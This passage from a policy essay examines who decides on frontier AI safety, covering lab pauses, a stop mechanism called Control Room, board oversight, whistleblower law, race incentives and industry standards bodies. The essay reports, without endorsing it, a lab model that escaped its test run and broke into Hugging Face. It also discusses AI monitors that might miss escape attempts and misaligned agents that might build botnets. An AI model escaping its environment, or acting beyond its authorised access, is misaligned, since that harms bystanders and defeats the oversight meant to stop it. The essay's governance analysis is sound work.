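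OpenAI then ordered a wider pause. Infobae and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* both attribute that order to the company, rather than to a named executive or the foundation's committee. Accounts of its scope differ slightly. In September, Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026) described a halt to tests and development in which the most advanced models could use external tools, while IT之家 later described a halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models.

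The company set its own conditions for resuming work. According to Origo, the company would restart once it was satisfied that it had closed the gap and further security tests had found nothing similar. It would never resume the run that had escaped, and would begin a new one with extra safety changes. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that training started again on 1 October, after 11 days, with models cut off from the internet.

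Two of the changes affect who can stop a model. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company called rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on the framework for them. An approved case may therefore be much less thorough than the documents that aviation or nuclear regulators see.

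The other change is a system called Control Room. Every research job gets an identification number, and before each response, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A researcher or the monitor, also an AI model, can withdraw permission. The job then stops receiving output within 35 seconds, even if its own program ignores the order to stop. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail until it recovers.

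If the monitor had sent such an order with its alert on 20 September, the model would have stopped before 10:03. Control Room would have saved almost no time if a person still had to decide, because the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. The change is therefore useful mainly because stopping a run no longer depends on a person who may be unsure of their authority. The change covers only internal research, since OpenAI says it could already withdraw public models quickly.

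News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common industry standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was independent of any safety incident. Each company decided for itself whether to stop and when it had done enough to resume.

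### What a board committee could add

The Accord's independent board committee would hear directly from internal and external reviewers, which is valuable because findings can get milder at each step up the management chain. An employee who finds a broken safeguard usually reports to a manager, who reports to an executive with a launch date to meet. Directors are harder to keep in the dark, as Toner complained happened at OpenAI, when they hear from the auditor themselves. If a committee had asked in August exactly who would stop a run at 10:32, it might have exposed the confusion a month before it mattered.

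The committee's powers are less clear. Suppose that days before a model's release, an auditor tells the committee that a monitor misses one in five escape attempts. The committee must ensure that someone fixes the monitor, but the Accord doesn't say that the release has to wait. Management could promise a fix by the spring and release the model on schedule. If the committee only receives reports, learning about the danger gives its members no more power over the release.

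In financial audits of companies listed in the United States, the board's audit committee hires the outside auditor, sets its pay and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Under the Accord, the company hires the safety auditor. If the committee did so instead, an executive who disliked a report could not pick a friendlier firm for the following year. The committee would also need a few technical staff of its own, because a director who is legally independent may know nothing about training AI models.

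The committee would make the least difference at OpenAI, which already has one with the power to delay a launch. It could add much more at Meta and SpaceX, but directors there depend on the votes of the person they may need to overrule. Fixed terms and a duty to publish the reason for any early departure would at least make it embarrassing to remove a member for being difficult.

### Staff as a check

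Employees are often the first to know that a safeguard is failing, and the labs need them. Top researchers can resign and join a competitor within days, which gives them influence that most corporate staff lack.

Employees have used their influence for different ends. The letter of November 2023 restored Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who led the company's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed sides, left the same week. OpenAI did not give up any product or launch as a result.

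Staff concern seems to have had more influence in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, saw the August pause as a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and linked it to how researchers would have reacted without one. In September, after employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. The security incidents happened over the same months, so it is hard to say how much the resignations alone achieved.

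Resigning also has a downside for safety. The person who leaves can no longer see test results or object in meetings, and if the most worried people leave first, the remaining staff will be less worried on average. An employee who stays and speaks out is more useful to the public, as long as the company can't punish them for it.

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. After journalists revealed this in May 2024, the company dropped the terms and released former staff from them. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts,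 and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

California's SB 53 made some of this a legal requirement. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and brief its officers and directors on the reports at least once a quarter. The developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

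The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who noticed an ignored alert might have to rely on older, more general laws. It doesn't cover telling a newspaper. An employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic, which is hard to judge from one team's small part of a large system. The quarterly briefing may be the more useful provision, because it gives directors a source of bad news that the chief executive didn't choose.

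## Is it wrong for a few firms to decide?

A board that is told about every known risk can still approve a dangerous model. Most of the people its mistake would harm have no vote at the company, and many have never used its products. Critics object to this on grounds of harm to outsiders, competition and democratic principle, and some of their objections would hold even if every lab were well run.

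### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company a profit of B. With probability p the release causes harm worth H, and the company bears only a share s of that harm. A company that cares only about money releases the model when

B > spH

Society needs a different test. Users gain something from the model beyond what they pay for it (call this C), and somebody has to bear every dollar of the harm. The release is worthwhile when

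B + C > pH

Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Based on that warning, let H be $300 billion, and suppose for illustration that p is 2%, B is $2 billion, C is $1 billion and s is 5%. The company expects to gain $2 billion and lose $300 million from the harm, so it releases the model. Society gains $3 billion from the release, but its expected loss is $6 billion.

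The company's decision won't always be wrong. If users gained $5 billion instead of $1 billion, the same release would be good for society, and the company would have made the right choice without considering anyone else. A company can also be too cautious and drop a model that would have helped people a lot but earned it little. The objection is that a company's own profit or loss is a poor guide to whether the public should want the release.

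In this example the company would hold back only if it bore more than a third of the harm. Liability is the obvious way to raise its share, but a company can't lose more than it is worth:

| What the company stands to lose | Share of harm (s) | Expected cost | Does it release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest fines and some customers | 5% | $0.3bn | Yes |
| Everything, if it is worth $60bn | 20% | $1.2bn | Yes |
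| The full $300bn, because it can afford to pay | 100% | $6bn | No |

Concern for reputation doesn't remove this limit, because lost customers and court damages both come out of the same $60 billion. Strict liability would therefore restrain a start-up far less than Google's parent company, which is worth trillions of dollars, even if their models were equally dangerous. Compulsory insurance could narrow the difference for moderate harms, but Anthropic has told investors that the damage from the worst harms might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

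Courts also take a long time. In the summer of 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children (Thomas 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The sum is large even for Meta, but the settlement came many years after the company had built the products, and an executive choosing a launch date may not expect to still be there when the company has to pay.

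People who run AI labs also live in the world they put at risk, so they have a reason to be careful that the owner of a polluting factory in a distant town may not have. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how fear of a disaster can also make them race harder. It models two developers racing to build highly capable AI, where a disaster would hurt both. If a developer believes its own safeguards are better than its rival's, then the more harm a disaster would do, the more willing it is to move first, because waiting would let the rival it considers riskier win.

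### The race between labs

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two labs might each choose between spending six more months on safeguards and releasing now. If both wait, each gains 6 points. If both rush, each gains 3. If only one rushes, it gains 9 and the other gains 1. Each lab gains more by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 3 points instead of 6.

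On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The letter says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

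OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the full text and a count of signatures, by which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI division. Many of the most senior researchers signed.

The labs' written rules also allow for competition. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every lab had such a clause, one careless company could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards, even if each kept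 them slightly stronger than that company's.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly for a similar reason. It feared a situation in which a careful lab pauses and careless ones carry on, but the July 2026 version of its scaling policy acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

Some critics doubt that the labs want coordination at all. Outlook Business reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, told Anthropic "you want the government to save us from... you", and that the AI researcher Gary Marcus described the company's talk of a pause as rhetoric ahead of its stock market listing. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. A leading company does stand to gain if everyone keeps their current position. But the incentive to race can be real even if those complaining about it would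 benefit from an agreement to slow down, and employees of companies in very different positions signed the same letter.

The labs' own conduct is better evidence that they exaggerate the pressure of competition. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September and Anthropic's six-week delay show that labs can wait for weeks, and perhaps months, despite competition. ABC News reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to deal with safety. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but no lab has offered to wait that long alone.

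It also matters whether a lab would still rush if it knew its rivals were waiting. Anthropic expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as quoted in Lawfare. Suppose rushing alone is worth 5 points to such a lab instead of 9, because a rushed model might cause a disaster. Waiting together, at 6 points, is then its best result, and it needs only proof that the others are waiting too. If rushing alone is still worth 9, proof isn't enough, because each lab would want to cheat and somebody would have to punish those that did.

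Amodei also thinks that competition can raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and reports that those companies almost always became more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few recruits. This is plausible for measures that would hurt a company less than losing a good researcher, and several labs did copy Anthropic's framework and its filters for biological weapons. Such pressure is much less likely to persuade a company to delay a flagship model for long. Amodei also concedes that a lab is best able to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

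### Mark Zuckerberg's alternative

Mark Zuckerberg rejects the idea that labs have to move together. In a September post quoted in the Associated Press article *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argued that each lab has a duty and a good reason to train its models only as fast as it can do so safely. Meta had delayed its AI agent, Muse, for several months to make it more secure, without first asking competitors to do the same. Thomas reported that Meta also uses independent evaluators in several areas, and that Zuckerberg thinks "other labs can just do this too".

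Zuckerberg's main argument is that a lab that neglects alignment will lose business because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly thinks companies should pause if they notice that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta opposes having any public or private body govern AI safety for the whole industry.

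This position has advantages. When one company is clearly responsible for a product, it can't blame a committee for a bad decision. The company usually knows the product best, and it can act the same day without waiting for five competitors to agree. Companies that decide separately also avoid the charge that they are forming a cartel by agreeing to slow down. Zuckerberg also doesn't oppose checks as such. Two weeks after the post, he signed the Accord and spoke in favour of its outside audits, according to B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026).

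Customers are a good check on some faults, because a customer whose agent books the wrong flight or deletes a folder will notice and can switch to another company. But they are a poor check when someone else gets hurt. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test, and customers could not have punished OpenAI beforehand by refusing to buy the prototype involved, because it was never for sale.

Zuckerberg's sentence is also about agents that are "misaligned with *them*", meaning their users. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers wants an agent that does exactly what it is told. Competition for that customer pushes a lab towards weaker refusals. Large businesses with reputations to protect spend far more money and push labs towards stronger refusals, but they mostly want agents that are safe for their own business.

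The case for leaving each company to answer for itself is therefore strongest for everyday defects and weakest for rare disasters that harm strangers. Zuckerberg could reply that liability covers those strangers, and it may for moderate harms, but the limit in the table still applies when the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

### A say for the people at risk

Even if liability worked perfectly and the labs stopped racing, some people would still object to a handful of executives deciding how much danger everyone else should live with. This objection doesn't depend on the executives being greedy or foolish.

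The philosopher Philip Pettit made the underlying argument in *Republicanism* (1997), a book about freedom that doesn't discuss AI. Pettit holds that a person is unfree when somebody else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used badly. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but only while the master stays kind. To be free, the slave needs some way to control or contest what the master does. Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) applies a similar idea to companies, arguing that many employers govern their workers much as an unelected government would.

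Unlike Anderson's workers, who took the job and can resign, a person whose hospital might lose its computers to a rogue AI agent has agreed to nothing and can't leave. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that behaves badly ("exit") and complaining or voting ("voice"). Competition lets a lab's customers exit, but bystanders need a voice because switching from one chatbot to another doesn't remove the risk from either.

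One reply is that everyone imposes risks on strangers. A driver doesn't ask pedestrians for permission before every trip. But a legislature sets the speed limit, pedestrians can vote for a lower one, and most of them also benefit from cars. AI labs mostly choose their own limits, and the benefits of their releases are shared less evenly than the risks. A shareholder in an AI company gains far more from a release than a farmer in Malawi, who might suffer just as much from a disaster.

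A better reply is that voters already have a say, because Congress could pass a law on frontier models at any time, and until it does, companies may do what the law allows. This is partly right, since labs haven't seized their power from anyone. But Congress has been at an impasse, which isn't the same as deciding that labs should choose. Legislators also can't judge risks they don't know about. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, says he wants democratic processes to settle the pace of AI, and thinks this is impossible unless labs tell the public and policymakers what they are training and using internally.

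Societies routinely leave estimates of risk to experts and decisions about which risks are worth taking to elected officials. Some defenders of the labs argue that questions about AI safeguards are too technical for the public. That is partly true of measurement, since few voters could design a good test of hacking ability, but it isn't true of deciding how much risk is acceptable. A biologist can estimate that a model adds a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a deadly outbreak, but biological expertise isn't enough to judge whether faster drug discovery is worth that chance.

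It is harder to say whose voice should count. A disaster could affect the whole world, so a decision by American voters would still leave out most of the people at risk. One approach is to ask what people would agree to if they didn't know who they would be. The philosopher Iason Gabriel applies this test, which comes from John Rawls, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel thinks people behind this "veil of ignorance" would probably agree that AI should be safe, with less risk of accident and misuse. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

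Asking whether everyone would agree to a policy rules out some options, such as a release that makes a few people rich by exposing everyone else to disaster. The question can improve a decision, but it doesn't give anyone else a say, because an executive can answer it alone and may well conclude that everyone would have agreed with the decision.

Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. Its policy states that the best way to implement its safety recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Neither statement obliges Anthropic to wait until society has had that say.

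### Fewer deciders, fewer mistakes

So far the objection has been that too few people decide. For some dangers, the larger problem may be that too many can.

Imagine five labs that have each built a model which would be harmful to release. Each lab means well, tests its model and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If e is the chance that one lab gets it wrong and n is the number of labs, the chance that at least one of them releases is

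1 − (1 − e)^n

Suppose each lab independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release. The chance that at least one lab makes this mistake is 10% with one lab, 41% with five and over 99% with fifty. If a single release is enough to do the damage, the most optimistic lab decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the "unilateralist's curse" in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, and compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated the prize the most.

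The unilateralist's curse can arise even when deciders have good motives and no general tendency towards optimism. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each decider's estimate of an action's value is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the true value is negative by as much as the typical error in the estimates, there is about an even chance that at least one of four independent deciders will take the action.

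Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The deciders can pool their evidence, which labs could partly do by sharing test results. They can also demand a bigger margin of safety. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, each of four deciders should act only if its estimate of the benefit is larger than the typical error in such estimates. Or they can take a majority vote and obey it. If the five labs did this, the chance of wrongly approving the release would fall from 41% to about 1%, because at least three labs would have to make the same mistake.

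A rule that requires everyone to agree would create the opposite problem. If each of five labs could veto a *good* release, and each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging it, they would wrongly block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council veto as an example. Decisions about AI should therefore not rest with any single optimist or pessimist.

The formula depends on the labs making mistakes independently, which they don't entirely do. They hire from the same small group of researchers and use many of the same tests. If all five relied on one faulty test for biological weapons, they would fail together, so five labs would be no more dangerous than one, and the majority vote would be much less useful.

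A single decider could also make worse decisions. In the example, one lab would have to make the wrong call about 41% of the time to be as dangerous as the five together. That error rate seems high, but a monopoly might become careless without competitors to expose its mistakes. It would also be under no pressure to race them, which could make it more careful. The argument concerns only the number of deciders, so it supports a single regulator at least as well as a single company.

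History raises another doubt because, as Bostrom and colleagues admit, much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries tried to stop. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back more than enough.

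This is a strong argument for protecting a lab employee who reports a hidden danger, since the job discourages reporting, but a weak one for letting any lab release any model. A company that launches a powerful model can expect revenue, publicity and a higher valuation, so social pressure doesn't hold it back as it did Ellsberg. A company can reverse many releases by switching off a model that runs on its own servers. The curse is worst for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

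Majority voting among labs would do little for legitimacy. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case where two of the three parties able to take an action favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They also note that such a vote can be skewed because people who thought the project was a bad idea never acquired the ability to carry it out. For example, a researcher who considered frontier AI too dangerous to build didn't found a lab, and so wouldn't get a vote.

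### Asking the public

Labs could answer some of these objections by consulting people outside the company. Polls give a rough idea of what they would hear. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. When Gallup asked people that year to choose between two priorities for the government, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

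Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed, so the 80% may include some who would accept a voluntary scheme with outside auditors, which the question didn't mention. Pew also found that 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Most Americans seem to distrust self-regulation, but many of them also distrust government regulation, the most obvious alternative.

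Labs also survey the public. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Nearly half put curing diseases among their top three hopes, and 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to AI. Such answers can help a company choose what to work on, but it can't learn from them how large a chance of a catastrophic cyberattack people would accept in return for a cure.

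In 2023, Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI that gave the public some influence over a model. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. For the experiment, it worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to have about 1,000 Americans draft an alternative. The group was broadly representative of US adults, though the organisers screened out people unfamiliar with AI. Participants submitted statements and voted on one another's through a website called Polis, casting more than 38,000 votes on over 1,100 statements.

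Roughly half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine categories, including age, race and disability.

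The experiment showed that a lab can turn public input into a working model without making it less capable. But Anthropic and its partner chose the participants, wrote the opening statements, filtered the later ones and translated the results into principles for training. The resulting model was a research project and did not replace the company's product. Anthropic did adopt one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, for the Claude 3 models it released in 2024.

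In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways, such as online deliberation, of involving the public in decisions about how AI should behave. In 2025, it surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries, who ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged.

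Participants in both projects considered how a chatbot should answer. They weren't asked whether the company should train a more powerful model, how much risk of a cyberattack was acceptable, or when to release a model. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's more recent discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These discussions may well improve the company's thinking, but the groups have no power to block its decisions.

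A lab could give the public more power without waiting for a law. Before its next major release, it could ask a randomly chosen panel of a thousand people to set the highest acceptable risk of a serious cyberattack. It could give the panel independent experts and several weeks to study the question, and promise in advance to follow the answer. The panel would still exist only because the lab chose to create it, and a thousand people can't speak for everyone at risk, but the lab would have given up a decision it now makes alone.

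## Could an industry standards body do the job?

A lab that doesn't want to decide alone can hand some decisions to a body it shares with its competitors. Stockbrokers, chemical companies and nuclear plant operators have set up such bodies, with very uneven results. In 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed one for frontier AI, and three labs began planning one.

### Demis Hassabis's proposal

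Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026, a few weeks after a chaotic episode in Washington. The Commerce Department had put two new Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic had to switch them off worldwide and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

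Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests that the United States set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The industry would provide most of the money, since the body would need expensive researchers and a lot of computing power. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public. All other models are exempt.
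2. A lab with such a model voluntarily submits it for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around its guardrails. Federal agencies and the national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Labs help to design the tests at first. Later the body writes its own and keeps them secret, so that labs can't train their models to pass.
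5. Once the process has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass it before anyone can deploy it in the US market.

If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

The written proposal says only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that the board would have an independent majority and that the body would answer to the US government, ideally starting work before the end of the year. The independent majority is important because the companies under review would provide most of the body's funding.

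In the voluntary phase, the body would set the standard and check the model, but the lab would still decide whether to release it. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab that handed over its model two days before launch would have complied. The full 30 days would be about as long as the 20 business days in the European code of practice. Making testing compulsory would almost certainly require an act of Congress, and Hassabis doesn't say who would judge whether the tests were ready for that.

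Even the compulsory version would apply only when a lab wanted to deploy a model in the American market, so the body might never have examined the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Hassabis would only recommend that labs vet key staff and maintain strong internal security.

The chief executives of three rival labs, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, welcomed the plan within a day, TechCentral reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

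### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a joint body before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight.

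They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists its proposed tasks:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release;
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- defining how the labs' voluntary commitments should work in practice;
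- setting qualifications for the auditors who examine models and labs.

The third task could do a lot of good. The Authority could make the six companies' reviews comparable by specifying how long an audit under the Accord lasts, which records the auditor sees and what the public gets to read. But the Accord's hiring deadline is the end of December, so the first auditors will probably start before the Authority has said what an auditor needs to know.

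Members of the working group disagree about whether the Authority should test models itself. Some think that CAISI, the government's testing office, lacks the resources to do it thoroughly. The membership rules and the exact definition of a frontier model are also undecided, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, pointed out that the plan's enforcement powers are unclear too.

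The group has considered former advisers to both Trump and Biden for chief executive, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for chair. Its possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject well, but Barnes would be advising on standards that her own organisation has to meet. The group had reportedly not yet approached some of the people on its lists.

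The three labs originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly. Officials then told the labs to find a consensus within the industry before the government got involved. This gives Meta and Nvidia something close to a veto, since a consensus would need their agreement and they haven't given it.

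The three labs hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It did not appear to have started work by early December. Some company representatives still hoped the government would have a role later. The three labs and Microsoft had already founded a safety association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to public worry.

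### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, nonprofit organisation, but federal law gives it most of its power. Firms that trade securities for the public in the United States generally have to belong to it. In 1938, Congress first allowed brokers' associations to regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets.

To adopt a new rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which asks for public comments and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's examiners inspect every member firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand documents and testimony. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that has broken the rules, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood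 $57 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed, and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million.

The two AI plans would copy only some of this:

| Question | FINRA | Hassabis's body | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by federal law | Not at first; later, frontier models need a pass for the US market | No |
| Does the government approve its rules? | Yes, through the SEC | Federal oversight, but no stated approval procedure | No |
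| Does it carry out examinations? | Yes, of firms | Yes, of models | Undecided |
| Can it impose fines? | Yes | Not in the proposal | Undecided |
| Can it keep a company out of the market? | Yes, by expelling it | Later, one model at a time | No |

Suppose a lab would lose $300 million in business by waiting for a test to finish. If the lab cared only about money, a fine the size of Robinhood's wouldn't stop it from releasing early, even if it was certain to be caught, but losing the whole American market would. Brokers fear expulsion from FINRA because it generally forces them to close. A lab expelled from SAFA would lose a badge and some reputation but could go on selling.

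The legal backing also limits what FINRA can do. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court said a private body probably can't exercise that much government power unsupervised. Congress would face a similar question if it let an AI standards body ban models.

A standards body with strong powers can still miss serious problems in activities it doesn't oversee. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but missed the largest Ponzi scheme in history, which Madoff ran through the firm's investment advisory business. FINRA had no authority over investment advisers. The SEC did, and it missed the fraud as well. An AI standards body that only tested models before release would similarly not cover what happens inside the labs.

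### Responsible Care

The best evidence on self-regulation without penalties comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies pledged to follow codes on several subjects, including pollution and plant safety. They assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

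Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the government's register of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Members of the programme did not reduce their pollution faster than other companies and, if anything, improved more slowly. Dirtier companies were also more likely to belong, which suggests that some joined more for the programme's reputation than for its discipline. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

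This was not a randomised experiment, so companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data didn't capture. But in 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a different method and got an even worse result, estimating that membership *raised* a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

In a separate study, the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by more than half. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Companies seem to have used the programme to improve at things they already had reason to care about. Similarly, an AI body without penalties might help labs stop their agents from deleting customers' files, but do much less about dangers that fall mainly on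 strangers.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry did far better. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends a team that includes staff from other companies to a plant for around two weeks. The team watches the operators at work, and the institute then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the industry's chief executives do, at a meeting where the head of a badly run plant has to sit among their peers. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s.

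INPO can't take all the credit, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission became stricter over the same period and could close a plant that ignored INPO's advice. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO grades when it sets premiums.

Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), shows how much the institute depended on the regulator. INPO's inspectors understood the problem at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and criticised the plant for years, but its owner did little and INPO couldn't force it to do more. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that management was to blame, and the two most senior executives soon left.

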